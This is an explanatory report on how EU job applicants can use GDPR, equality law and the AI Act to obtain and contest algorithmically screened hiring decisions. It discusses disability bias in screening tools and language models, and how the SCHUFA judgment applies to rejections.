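# How job applicants can use EU data protection rights to see and contest algorithmic hiring decisions

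## Algorithmic screening of applicants and the EU rules that apply to it

Algorithmic screening is the use of software to score, rank, filter or reject job applicants. The software can be as simple as one yes-or-no rule on a web form or as complex as a language model that reads CVs and marks interview answers. In the European Union, the main law on what employers may do with applicants' information is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives applicants, as "data subjects" (people whose data an organisation holds), a right to see their data and have mistakes corrected. If a decision has serious consequences and no person played a meaningful part in it, the GDPR also restricts the decision and gives the applicant ways to contest it.

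Most EU labour legislation protects employees, and Parviainen (2026) notes in *AI and Algorithmic Recruitment Systems under EU Law* that it does not apply before the employment relationship begins. It therefore gives rejected applicants no right to learn how the employer chose. They have to rely on the GDPR, equality law and, in time, the EU's AI Act.

It is hard to establish how many employers screen applicants this way. European Employment Services, the EU's job-mobility network, says that 70% of European human resources professionals use AI tools in recruitment, but Parviainen checked the underlying figures and found that they seem to concern human resources work in general. Algorithmic screening appeals to employers largely because they receive so many applications. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average job posting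 draws more than 100 candidates, and applicants who use AI to write their applications are pushing that number up.

### From application form to recruiter

Some of the best recent evidence on how employers use these tools comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which contacted 37 employers during 2025. The *Introduction* to its report explains how it chose them. Employers arrange the hiring stages differently and skip some, but according to the report's *Key findings*, most of the automation comes early, before the applicant has dealt with any person.

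Screening often begins with knockout questions, also known as "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country or, if the job needs one, a driving licence. Under the simplest kind of rule, a "no" ends the application without anyone seeing it. The ICO takes the view that such a filter does not make a "decision", because it enforces a fixed rule without evaluating the applicant. That guidance covers UK law and does not settle the point under the GDPR.

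Applications that remain go to a parser, software that extracts job titles, dates, degrees and skills from a CV and sorts them into fields. Older tools look for set keywords. Parviainen reports that newer ones can recognise synonyms and infer equivalent skills from ordinary prose, though tools that rely on large language models can also produce plausible but false statements about an applicant. Parsing need not end an application by itself, but if the parser misreads a date, the wrong date feeds into the score, and a recruiter who sees only the score has no reason to check it against the CV.

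The next stage turns the fields into a score. In some tools, the recruiter weights features that suit the job, such as adaptability. Other tools find correlations between earlier applicants' characteristics and the outcomes of their applications, and use these to predict how a new applicant would do. The employer can then set a threshold, or rank everyone and take the top fifty. The difference matters to an applicant who wants to know why she failed, because a score of 58 fails a threshold of 60 however weak the competition was, whereas a rank depends on who else applied. Either way, a low result can mean rejection before a recruiter has looked at the application, as the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns.

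A test or a recorded interview often follows. Some employers use games to measure soft skills, and the model behind the game may estimate a competency directly or measure how similar the applicant is to current employees. In a recorded interview, the applicant answers set questions alone on camera. Fabris and colleagues describe models that infer personality and "hireability" from facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice. The ICO found no employer that used emotion detection, but it did find tools that score interview transcripts and evaluate the tone of an applicant's speech. Each test or interview can have its own cut-off, so an applicant can also be rejected at this stage without anyone having watched the recording.

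At the last stage, the recruiter usually sees a dashboard of scores. Most employers told the ICO that a person takes over here, since a manager selects who goes forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* suggests that this is not true for low scorers. In one case study, the tool labels each applicant red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all of them, but in practice reads the green files first, looks at some of the amber ones, and rejects the red ones after a glance, without considering the applications. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

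The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 employers it looked at were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, although most of the 37 thought they were not doing so. The ICO sought out employers that showed signs of using such tools, so the proportion can't be applied to the whole economy. But the finding suggests that an employer's sincere belief that a recruiter makes the decisions is weak evidence of what happened to any one applicant.

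### An applicant with a score of 58

A hypothetical applicant has a two-year gap in her CV because she was in medical treatment. She applies through an employer's own website, and the employer screens applications with a tool licensed from a vendor. The tool gives her a score of 58, below the employer's threshold of 60, and the employer rejects her by email on 1 March.

She cannot tell from the email that there was a score or a threshold, or whether anyone read her application. She suspects she was rejected because of the gap, and she may be right, but the gap may also have had no effect. The parser could have missed a qualification, or the tool could have given little weight to experience she thought important. The employer may not know the reason either. Parviainen notes that employers seldom build these systems and can struggle to understand how they work.

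### Employer, vendor and job platform

To use her rights under the GDPR, the applicant has to know whom to ask. The controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, must answer her. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions.

The employer is nearly always a controller, because it chose to collect applications and put them through the tool. Hiring an agency to do the work does not by itself change this. An organisation can be a controller of data it cannot access, so the employer can still be a controller of a score that is stored on the vendor's server and that its own staff never opened.

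The vendor is a processor as long as it only scores applications for the employer, as the employer instructs. When the ICO audited developers of recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024, it found that several had wrongly described themselves as processors. Some had tried to pass all responsibility to the employers who used their tools, usually under vague contracts. The clearest example in the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) is a vendor that uses the applicant data it handles for one employer to develop a central model for all its customers. That vendor is a controller for that use, whatever its contract says. The ICO was applying UK law, but the GDPR defines controller and processor in the same way.

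Job platforms and recruitment agencies can hold more than one role at once. Parviainen recounts an example from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's data protection authorities coordinate. A recruitment agency looks for candidates both in its own database and among the CVs that the employer has received directly. The two companies' decisions depend on each other, so they are joint controllers of the matching. The agency remains the sole controller for running its database, and the employer for the later interviews and contracts.

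An applicant can send her request to the employer, because a processor has to help the controller answer it. If two companies are joint controllers, she can send it to either. If she applied through a platform that keeps its own profile of her, a second request to the platform might reveal data that the employer never held.

### The GDPR provisions an applicant can use

Six articles do most of the work.

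| Article | What it provides | Example for the rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Notice when an organisation collects data from the person herself | The privacy notice on the application page |
| 14 | Notice when the data come from somewhere else | Data from a referee, a platform or a social media check |
| 15 | On request, a copy of the data and information about their use | Her CV as the parser recorded it, and her score |
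| 16 | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data | An employment date that the parser misread |
| 21 | Objection to processing that rests on legitimate interests or a public task | The employer's keeping her profile for future vacancies |
| 22 | Restriction of solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The rejection itself, if no person took a meaningful part |

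Articles 13 and 14 require the employer to inform applicants without being asked. If it makes solely automated decisions, the notice must disclose this and include meaningful information about the logic involved. In practice, notice is the weakest part of the scheme. Most of the privacy information that the ICO reviewed was too general to tell candidates how the employer used their data, and many employers left out automated decisions because they did not think they were making any. *Transparency in the datafied workplace* (Rigotti, Alves Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) surveyed several thousand workers and job applicants in the EU and four nearby countries, and found that transparency measures were fragmented and procedural where they existed at all. Respondents also reported that AI systems in recruitment collected data on more topics than workplace systems did, especially sensitive topics.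 The survey relies on recollection, so it misses tools that respondents never noticed. Still, both sets of findings suggest that many applicants will learn about the scoring only if they ask, so Article 15 is the natural place to start.

Articles 15 and 16 apply whether a person or a machine made the decision. Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions with sufficiently serious effects. It prohibits them unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, gives e-recruiting without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

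The right to object under Article 21 depends on the legal ground the employer relies on. Many employers in the ICO's sample relied on consent or contract, which the ICO considers unlikely to be appropriate in most recruitment. If an applicant objects, such an employer will probably reply that Article 21 does not apply, and she would then have to dispute the legal ground first. Article 9 separately forbids the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. The reason for a two-year gap in a CV may well be health data, even if the dates alone are not.

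UK law now differs from EU law. The ICO explains that since 5 February 2026, the UK has allowed solely automated decisions on almost any lawful basis, subject to safeguards, with a stricter rule for special category data such as health data.

### Equality law and the AI Act

An employer can handle an applicant's data with care and still discriminate against her. Three EU directives, which member states have put into national law, prohibit discrimination in hiring: the Race Equality Directive, the Gender Equality Directive and the Employment Equality Directive. The last covers disability and obliges employers to provide reasonable accommodation, meaning an adjustment for a disabled person unless this would impose a disproportionate burden. In one respect, it applies more widely than the GDPR. Parviainen gives the example of a disabled person whom the screening tool prevents from submitting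 an application. The employer holds no data about that person for her to request, but the directive could already apply.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the systems themselves and classes AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work can be exempt from this classification, but not if they profile people, and predicting how well an applicant would perform at work is profiling. Parviainen argues that a simple yes-or-no filter is probably not an AI system, because it infers nothing. The GDPR still covers such a filter. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, usually the vendor, but the employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. The Act also has its own right to an explanation of certain decisions. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to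 screen CVs may take on the provider's duties as well. The duties for high-risk recruitment systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. Until then, applicants have to rely mainly on the GDPR and equality law.

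## How screening tools disadvantage disabled applicants

The applicant who scored 58 never told the employer that she had been ill, but the gap in her CV may still have lowered her score. Much of the disadvantage that disabled people face from screening tools arises because the tools measure something that a disability or its treatment has affected, even though they have no field for disability. In other cases, the applicant mentions a disability and the tool scores her lower because of it.

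### CV gaps and past hires

A tool can penalise an employment gap through an explicit rule, such as rejecting anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools*, a US report on disability discrimination, gives the example of platforms that may reject people over gaps left by cancer treatment. A tool that scores total experience would also penalise a gap indirectly, because an applicant who spent two years out of work has two fewer years of experience.

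Some tools do not penalise gaps in a CV. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) examines one recruitment system whose matching step ignores dates and continuity, so a gap cannot lower the match. A recruiter who reads the CV afterwards could still hold the gap against the candidate.

A language model can express a favourable view of candidates with employment gaps and still give a lower score to a CV with a gap, so asking for its views is a poor substitute for testing it. When *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether candidates with gaps perform as well as others, all ten leaned towards agreeing. *BiasLab* also notes that no published study seems to have established whether people with gaps do perform equally well once hired, so an employer that penalises gaps has little evidence to rely on either.

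*Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process* (Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues, 2022) points out that AI generalises from a norm, and that disabled people are largely missing from the data behind that norm. If nearly everyone the employer hired before had an unbroken career, a model trained on those hires can learn to treat an unbroken career as a sign of a good employee, although nobody at the company decided that it was one.

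### Interviews, tests and online forms

Many interview platforms score small movements as well as the face and voice, according to *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026). Buyl and colleagues mention that some disabled candidates avoid eye contact. A tool that rewards eye contact would mark them down. Tools that score only the transcript can also disadvantage disabled applicants. *Screened Out* (2024), a report by Luria, Scherer and colleagues for the US Center for Democracy & Technology, cites several studies in which speech recognition worked less well for speakers with various disabilities. If the software transcribes an answer incorrectly, the tool scores words the applicant never said. An applicant who obtains both the recording and the transcript can check for such errors.

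*Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups and interviews with 19 disabled people in the United States about AI-scored video interviews. Participants felt that the video interviews took non-disabled behaviour as the standard, added to the information advantage employers already had, and intruded on their privacy. The study did not compare scores, so it does not show how often disabled applicants miss out on a job because of such an interview.

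Time limits are a more obvious obstacle. Someone who needs longer to read the questions, or who uses a screen reader, may know the answers but run out of time, so the score reflects speed as well as ability. Luria and colleagues asked 17 disabled people to take a personality test, cognitive tests and an AI-scored video interview. Some were in or looking for hourly jobs, and others were lawyers or law students. Participants generally thought the assessments were bad at measuring job-relevant skills, and one said it felt like a test of "how disabled are you?"

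Personality tests often score traits such as liveliness and positivity, which have no clear link to most jobs. Luria and colleagues warn that these tests may screen out people with autism, depression or anxiety. A US lawsuit against the software company Workday similarly alleges that the company's screening tools filtered out applicants with mental health conditions. The case was ongoing in May 2026, when the Institute for Human Rights and Business described it in *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026).

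Some applicants can't use the form or test at all. About a third of the participants in a study by the American Foundation for the Blind had difficulty accessing job applications and screening assessments. If a screen reader cannot find an unlabelled button, the applicant may have to stop before the tool has scored anything.

Large language models can also disadvantage disabled applicants because they process the application as ordinary text. That text might reveal a disability through a scholarship, a membership, or an answer on an equal opportunities form that somebody has passed to the model with the CV. This information can affect the model's output even if nobody instructed it to consider disability.

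Different records would expose each of these problems:

| How the disadvantage arises | Records that would show it |
|---|---|
| Penalty for a CV gap | Employment dates as the parser recorded them, anything the tool calculated from them (such as total years of experience), and how much it counted |
| Training on past hires | The characteristics the tool scored and the applicant's value for each; the make-up of the training data will be in the vendor's documentation, since it is not data about her |
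| Scoring of speech, face or eye contact | The recording, the machine transcript and the score for each trait |
| Timed tests and games | The time limit, her response times, unanswered items and any extra time the employer allowed |
| Inaccessible forms | Session logs, error messages, abandoned attempts and emails asking for an adjustment |
| A language model's reaction to a disability | The full text and instructions sent to the model, its score and any explanation it wrote |

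Few of these records prove anything on their own. A parsed date shows that the tool picked up the gap in a CV, but to find out whether the gap affected the score, someone has to score the same CV again with the gap filled in.

### Why disability is harder to test for than sex or age

An employer can check its tool for sex bias by comparing the pass rates of men and women. Both groups are usually large, and most application forms show which one an applicant belongs to. Checking for age bias is nearly as easy, since a graduation year gives a fair estimate of age.

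Disabilities vary widely. The UN disability convention covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments that, together with various barriers, hinder people's participation, and Nugent and Scott-Parker (2022) think that even this definition may not capture the complexity. A deaf applicant and an applicant with depression may have no difficulties in common. The overall pass rate for disabled applicants can therefore hide the fact that a tool rejects everyone with a particular impairment. Suppose that 100 of an employer's applicants have disclosed a disability, that five of them are blind, and that half of all applicants pass. A tool that rejects all five blind applicants but passes the other 95 at the usual rate would still pass 47 or 48 of the 100, and an auditor would probably attribute the shortfall from 50 to chance.

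Many disabled people also keep their disability to themselves. NBC DFW, a Texas television station, reports a survey in which 56% of disabled workers did not disclose that they needed accommodations. The exact figure deserves some caution because the survey comes from Inclusively, a company that sells workplace personalisation software. When disabled people don't disclose their disability, an audit counts them as non-disabled, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. Not disclosing doesn't always keep a disability private either. Some of Luria and colleagues' participants felt that the way they failed a test had revealed their disability against their will.

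Auditors have faced little legal pressure to overcome these problems. Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate* observes that New York City's audit law for hiring tools covers only race and gender, and that US guidance on disability assumes audits will use data that employers may not collect. Academic researchers often leave disability out too. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) planned almost 1.5 million requests to five language models, using twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs. The versions covered two genders and six racial or ethnic groups but did not vary disability.

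### Experiments on language models

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports the broadest experiment that includes disability. The researchers generated 100 fictional candidates for each of 177 US occupations and made eight versions of every CV, identical except for a short block that stated the candidate's gender, race and whether the candidate reported a disability. Each AI model then had to choose between two candidates 70,800 times. The two candidates also differed in their qualifications, so the researchers used regression to separate the effect of the disability statement from those of education, experience and skills.

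Twenty of the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had been through the extra training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. On average, the odds of these models selecting a disabled candidate were 6% lower than for an otherwise identical candidate, so if two candidates were equally qualified, the disabled one would win about 48 times in 100 instead of 50. That is a small penalty, but the models varied a good deal, with some favouring disabled candidates and others penalising them. An applicant who doesn't know which model an employer used can infer very little from the average.

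Two of the results are relevant to applicants like the one with the gap. The penalty was larger in occupations that employ more disabled people. The models also penalised disabled candidates further when a CV had no work experience section, on top of what any candidate lost for having no experience. But the experiment removed the whole work history, so it doesn't show how a two-year gap would affect them.

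Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested how answers to the disability question on an equal opportunities form affect which candidate a language model chooses. They showed five models three profiles with the same name, gender and race, and told the models that the candidates had similar qualifications. The profiles differed only in the answer to the disability question: yes, no, or "I do not want to answer". Across 102,000 samples and 16 occupations, all five models chose the candidate who answered "no" most often. Declining to answer did not reliably protect candidates. Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred the candidate who declined to the one who answered "yes", but GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. One explanation generated by Mistral was that the "no" candidate had built a career "without needing accommodations".

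This result is more consistent than Wang and colleagues', but the design probably exaggerates it. The models had to choose a candidate and could tell them apart only by the disability answer, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every choice. With real CVs, a difference in experience would often outweigh that preference. Even so, an employer has no good reason to send the answers on a monitoring form to the model that ranks candidates, and applicants would benefit from finding out whether it did.

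For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six language models generate 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers discussing a candidate for a teaching or software job. Of the conversations about disabled candidates, 99.7% contained at least one kind of language that the researchers classed as harmful, such as doubting the candidate's independence or valuing the candidate mainly for diversity. The figure was 43.3% for candidates with no stated identity, but this comes from only 60 conversations. Four widely used moderation tools flagged none of the harmful language.

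The categories behind the 99.7% figure are broad, and the figure is not a rejection rate. They include a remark that someone could be just as productive "with the right tools", which a real manager might make while planning to hire the person. The study is more useful for interpreting a tool's written explanations. If an explanation dwells on how a blind applicant would cope and barely mentions her experience, her disability was at least part of the assessment. An automatic filter for offensive language is unlikely to have caught such an explanation.

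An earlier experiment, reported in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024), drew attention to the problem. The researchers took the CV of one of their own team, a computer science student who had already passed a recruiter's initial screen for the job in question. They added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a membership, all related to a disability, and asked GPT-4 to rank the longer CV against the original. The additions should have made the CV stronger, but GPT-4 ranked the longer version first in only 15 of 60 trials. The results varied widely by disability, with the longer CV ranked first in five of ten trials for blindness, one of ten for deafness and none of ten for autism. These numbers are rough because there were only ten trials for each disability.

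Tests of newer models only partly replicate this result. Wang and colleagues found a much smaller penalty on average, and some of the models they tested showed none. They also stated the disability outright instead of implying it through awards, so some of the improvement may come from the study design. GPT-4 often justified its rankings by describing the candidate's research as narrow or distracted by advocacy, and a one-line disability statement provides no basis for that criticism. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and an employer may well be using a more recent one.

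Noise can also be mistaken for disability bias. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote CVs for 102 fictional candidates, then changed the wording or layout without changing the facts. In six tests of small open models, this altered the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates. For one model, the most disruptive change was the kind of scrambled layout that a parser can produce. The applicant with 58 points might have scored 61 with the same history in a different template. It may help her to ask for the text that the tool scored, as well as the file she uploaded.

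### How human recruiters compare

Human recruiters seem to disadvantage disabled applicants considerably more than the models do, on the one measure that allows a comparison. Wang and colleagues compare their result with a meta-analysis of 169 experiments from 2005 to 2020, in which researchers sent fictional applications to real employers. Applicants with a disability received 41% fewer positive responses. One US experiment found a smaller gap of 26%, still several times the models' 6%.

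The percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because the employers in those experiments were deciding whether to reply to an application, while the models had to choose one of two candidates. The 6% also covers only the reaction to a stated disability. Time limits, misheard speech and forms that a screen reader cannot use may well do more damage. An applicant who gets past the tool's bias may still face bias from the recruiter. Wang and colleagues are also concerned that if many employers adopt similar models, the same applicants may lose out everywhere, whereas a prejudiced employer affects only the people who apply there.

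Some disabled people do benefit from automation. A few participants in *Screened Out* found it useful to complete parts of the hiring process remotely and in their own time, as long as people supervised it. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz (2026) interviewed 17 job seekers who said that employers' AI systems misrepresented their professional identities. They responded by using their own AI tools to get past the screening and teaching one another how to do so. The benefit here came from AI that the applicants used themselves, so it is little evidence in favour of employers' tools.

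### Where debiasing falls short

The simplest remedy, hiding the disability from the tool, fails disabled candidates because other information still reveals it, as *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) explains. Even if the employer deleted every mention of health from an applicant's file, a gap in her work history could still reveal her disability.

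Another approach is to instruct the model to be fair. Glazko and colleagues customised GPT-4 with instructions about inclusion and disability justice, and it ranked the disability-related CV first in 37 of 60 trials, up from 15. The count rose from one in ten to nine in ten for deafness but stayed at two in ten for depression. Keita and colleagues cite later work by Karvonen and Marks (2025), in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompts included realistic detail about the hiring context. That work concerned race and gender, but it is a reason to doubt that a line in a prompt would fix disability bias in a working system.

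Alignment, the stage of training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences, seems to have made matters worse for disabled people. Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of models before and after alignment and found that it increased the disability penalty by 152%, from roughly 3% to roughly 8%. It also increased the models' preference for women and for Black candidates. In the one model family whose training data are fully public, the safety examples mentioned disability slightly less often than gender or race. Among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This difference could plausibly explain why alignment affected disabled candidates differently, but data from one model family can't settle it.

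Statistical correction has had some success. Glazko and colleagues describe a study by Kassier and colleagues (2023) of a real hiring assessment taken by 400,000 people. The developers had adjusted its scoring models to reduce differences between groups. The study compared candidates who used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who did not, and found the adjustments effective. But the developers could identify these candidates only because the test offered accommodations and the candidates used them. The method does not help applicants who don't disclose their disability, or whose condition is too rare to produce a usable sample.

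Buyl and colleagues explain that such corrections are hard to extend because adjusting a score fairly requires a model of how a disability limits performance on the test and how much that limitation matters for the job. The model must be specific enough to be useful without treating everyone with the same diagnosis alike. They give depression as an example of a condition that varies too much for automatic adjustment. Employers must also offer reasonable accommodation throughout the hiring process, and it is difficult to program a tool to judge what counts as reasonable.

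They conclude that disability needs a fundamentally different approach from other protected characteristics. They recommend that a person keep the decisive role, that employers look for risks to disabled applicants before using a tool, and that developers audit it for patterns of bias. The software could also suggest accommodations to the recruiter instead of adjusting the score. However, they say that human intervention is costly and not necessarily better. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) likewise argues, based on UK law, that organisations cannot look only at a decision process's outcomes. For example, correcting the pass rate does not help a blind applicant who could not open the test.

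## Deciding whether a rejection was a restricted automated decision

A rejected applicant can always ask for her data, but her rights to have the tool's logic explained and to contest the result depend on whether Article 22(1) GDPR covers the rejection.

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency whose scores were in dispute. Under the Court's reading of Article 22(1), a rejection is covered only if it is a decision, is based solely on automated processing, and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Recital 71 gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of such a decision. Recitals are not binding as articles are, but the Court relied on this one to interpret Article 22. Most disputes about hiring tools are likely to depend on what counts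 as human intervention, which the recital does not define.

### The three conditions applied to a rejection

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly to cover any act that has the required effects, and held that even calculating a score can be a decision. This matters because an employer can argue in two ways that its tool's output was not a decision.

One argument that a rejection was not a restricted automated decision is that the tool only enforced a fixed rule. The ICO takes this view of simple knockout questions under UK law, and recital 71 lends it some support by describing a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. However, Article 22(1) covers automated processing "including profiling", which implies that it also covers processing without profiling. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making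 and Profiling* (2017), which the EDPB later endorsed, describe speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decisions that need not involve profiling. On that reading, a web form that rejects everyone without a driving licence also makes an automated decision. The SCHUFA judgment did not settle the point, because credit scoring is plainly profiling.

The other argument is that only the final choice of whom to hire counts as the decision. The data protection authority in the German state of Saxony made this argument in its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht des Sächsischen Datenschutzbeauftragten 2019*. The state government was planning a single applicant management system for its ministries. Software would assess and rank the applicants, and officials would use the ranking to decide whom to interview. The authority concluded that Article 22 did not apply, because the ranking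 was a basis for a later hiring decision that would not itself be automated.

Spain's labour ministry published the opposite view three years later. Its guide for employers, *Algorithmic information in the workplace* (Galdon Clavell, Ginès i Fabrellas and colleagues, 2022), describes an algorithm that picks the ten best candidates for a vacancy and automatically rules out the rest. The guide classes this as an automated decision even if people then evaluate the ten, because human intervention is required throughout the process.

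Neither document binds a court, but the Spanish view fits the GDPR better. For an applicant ranked eleventh, the hiring process ended when the software cut the list off after the top ten, and the employer's care in considering the remaining candidates made no difference to her. The 2019 Saxon report also predates SCHUFA, in which the Court refused to treat a score as a mere preparatory act, so it now gives employers only weak support.

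To decide whether a rejection was "solely" automated, courts and authorities ask whether any human involvement was meaningful. Otherwise, an employer could avoid the restriction by having someone press a button to send each batch of rejections. The involvement must also concern the individual applicant. A manager who chose the threshold of 60 six months ago only decided how the tool would work. If that counted as involvement, Article 22 would never apply, since people configure every tool.

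A rejected applicant usually has no contract to lose, so the rejection may have no legal effect in the strict sense, but it can still affect her in a similarly significant way. The Working Party lists decisions that deny someone an employment opportunity as an example, alongside decisions about credit, health services and university admission. The applicant loses the chance to compete for the job even if, as an employer might argue, she would probably not have got it. Recital 71 would make little sense if only the likely winner could complain.

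Not every use of a tool has such an effect. If software decides only the order in which a recruiter reads the applications, and the recruiter reads them all with equal care, being fortieth instead of fourth may make very little difference to an applicant. How small an effect can count is still in dispute outside hiring. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* sets out a collective claim in which a Dutch foundation argues that Uber's automated pay rates and ride allocation breach Article 22, although each decision concerns only one trip.

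### A prohibition or a right to object

For years, lawyers disagreed about what an employer has to do if all three conditions are met. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR* noted that the article could be read either as a prohibition or as only a right to object. If it is a prohibition, an employer needs a valid exception before it automatically rejects anybody, whereas under a right to object it can reject applicants automatically until one of them invokes that right.

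The wording of Article 22 gives some support to reading it as a right to object, but its exceptions suggest a prohibition. The article describes a "right not to be subject" to a decision and appears among the other rights of data subjects, whereas Article 9 states outright that processing health data "shall be prohibited". However, one of the exceptions in Article 22 is the person's explicit consent, and an employer would hardly need consent for a decision that was lawful until the applicant objected. Recital 71 also states that automated decisions "should be allowed" in the listed cases, which suggests that they are otherwise forbidden.

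The Working Party's guidelines interpreted Article 22(1) as a prohibition, according to *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* describes the former UK version in the same way. The Court of Justice settled the matter for the EU in SCHUFA, holding that Article 22(1) lays down a "prohibition in principle" and that a breach can occur even if nobody invokes it individually.

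The applicant who scored 58 benefits from this even though she knew nothing about the tool. If no person took a meaningful part in her rejection and no exception applied, the employer broke the law when it sent the email on 1 March, even though she had not objected beforehand. The employer must also be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's principles, including lawfulness, so it should have identified its exception before it started using the tool.

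### The SCHUFA judgment

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but would not disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only passed information to its business partners, and that they made the decisions.

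OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in her legal protection. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The lender would have to explain it but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Wiesbaden court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

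The Court of Justice found that all three conditions were met, so SCHUFA itself had made an automated decision about OQ. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The Court also concluded that the score played a determining role and affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

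The Court then explained why it rejected a narrower reading. If the score were only a preparatory act, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another formally make the decision. The person would also be unable to get the explanation required by Article 15(1)(h), for the reason that had concerned the Wiesbaden court.

The Court applied the "solely automated" condition to the making of the score, where no employee was involved, and considered the bank's behaviour only when it assessed the score's effect. It did not ask whether a bank employee had looked at OQ's application. A human at the end of a hiring process therefore does not rule out an automated decision earlier on. Law360's commentary *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* draws the same conclusion, because bank staff, even if they took part, followed the scores in almost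 all cases.

The judgment leaves two things uncertain. The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", and it used "almost all cases" to describe the facts before it, so a looser connection between the score and the decision might also be enough. The case also involved three separate parties, the agency, the lender and the borrower, so an employer that does its own scoring can argue that the judgment does not cover its situation.

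### A vendor's score, an unread list and a recruiter who always agrees

A company that keeps its own profiles of job seekers and sells employers a "match score" for each of them is in a position very close to SCHUFA's, if it is a controller. Ruth Boardman of Bird & Bird explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the judgment places the duty to comply with Article 22 on the maker of the score as well as the company that uses it. Whether the score is a restricted decision then depends on how employers behave. If 200 applicants score below 60 and the employer interviews two of them, a low score has led to rejection in 99% of cases, which must count as "almost all". If the employer interviews 70 of the 200, the score has influenced the outcome but would be hard to call determining. The answer becomes a matter of opinion somewhere between these two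 cases.

Most vendors, though, score applicants on the employer's instructions and are processors, so the score is part of the employer's own processing. SCHUFA may not apply in these cases, because there is no independent agency and the employer can get the missing explanation from its vendor. But the employer then can't attribute the decision to anyone else, so its whole procedure, from the score to the rejection email, has to include meaningful human involvement. A procedure in which the tool automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60 does not include any.

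An employer may also say that the score is only one of several criteria. Whether that is true depends on when the employer uses the score. If a recruiter combines it with her own reading of the cover letter, the score may well not be decisive. But if the software applies the threshold first and the recruiter reads only the letters of applicants who pass, the other applicants' letters have no effect on their rejection.

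A ranked list makes the human role look larger than it is. Suppose 400 people apply, a tool ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50 applications before choosing six people to interview. She will sincerely say that she made the selection, but this is true only of those 50. The other 350 received the same rejection email because of their rank, and nobody had considered their applications. The recruiter stopped at 50 to limit her workload, without knowing anything about the person in 51st place. A single hiring round can therefore contain meaningful human decisions about some applicants and solely automated decisions about others. To answer an applicant's question, an employer has to explain how it handled that person's application, not just describe its general process.

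The recruiter could change this by reading the rest, even briefly, if she were willing to move someone up. Reading a random sample of 20 lower-ranked applications would help check the tool, but only those 20 people would have a human involved in their decisions.

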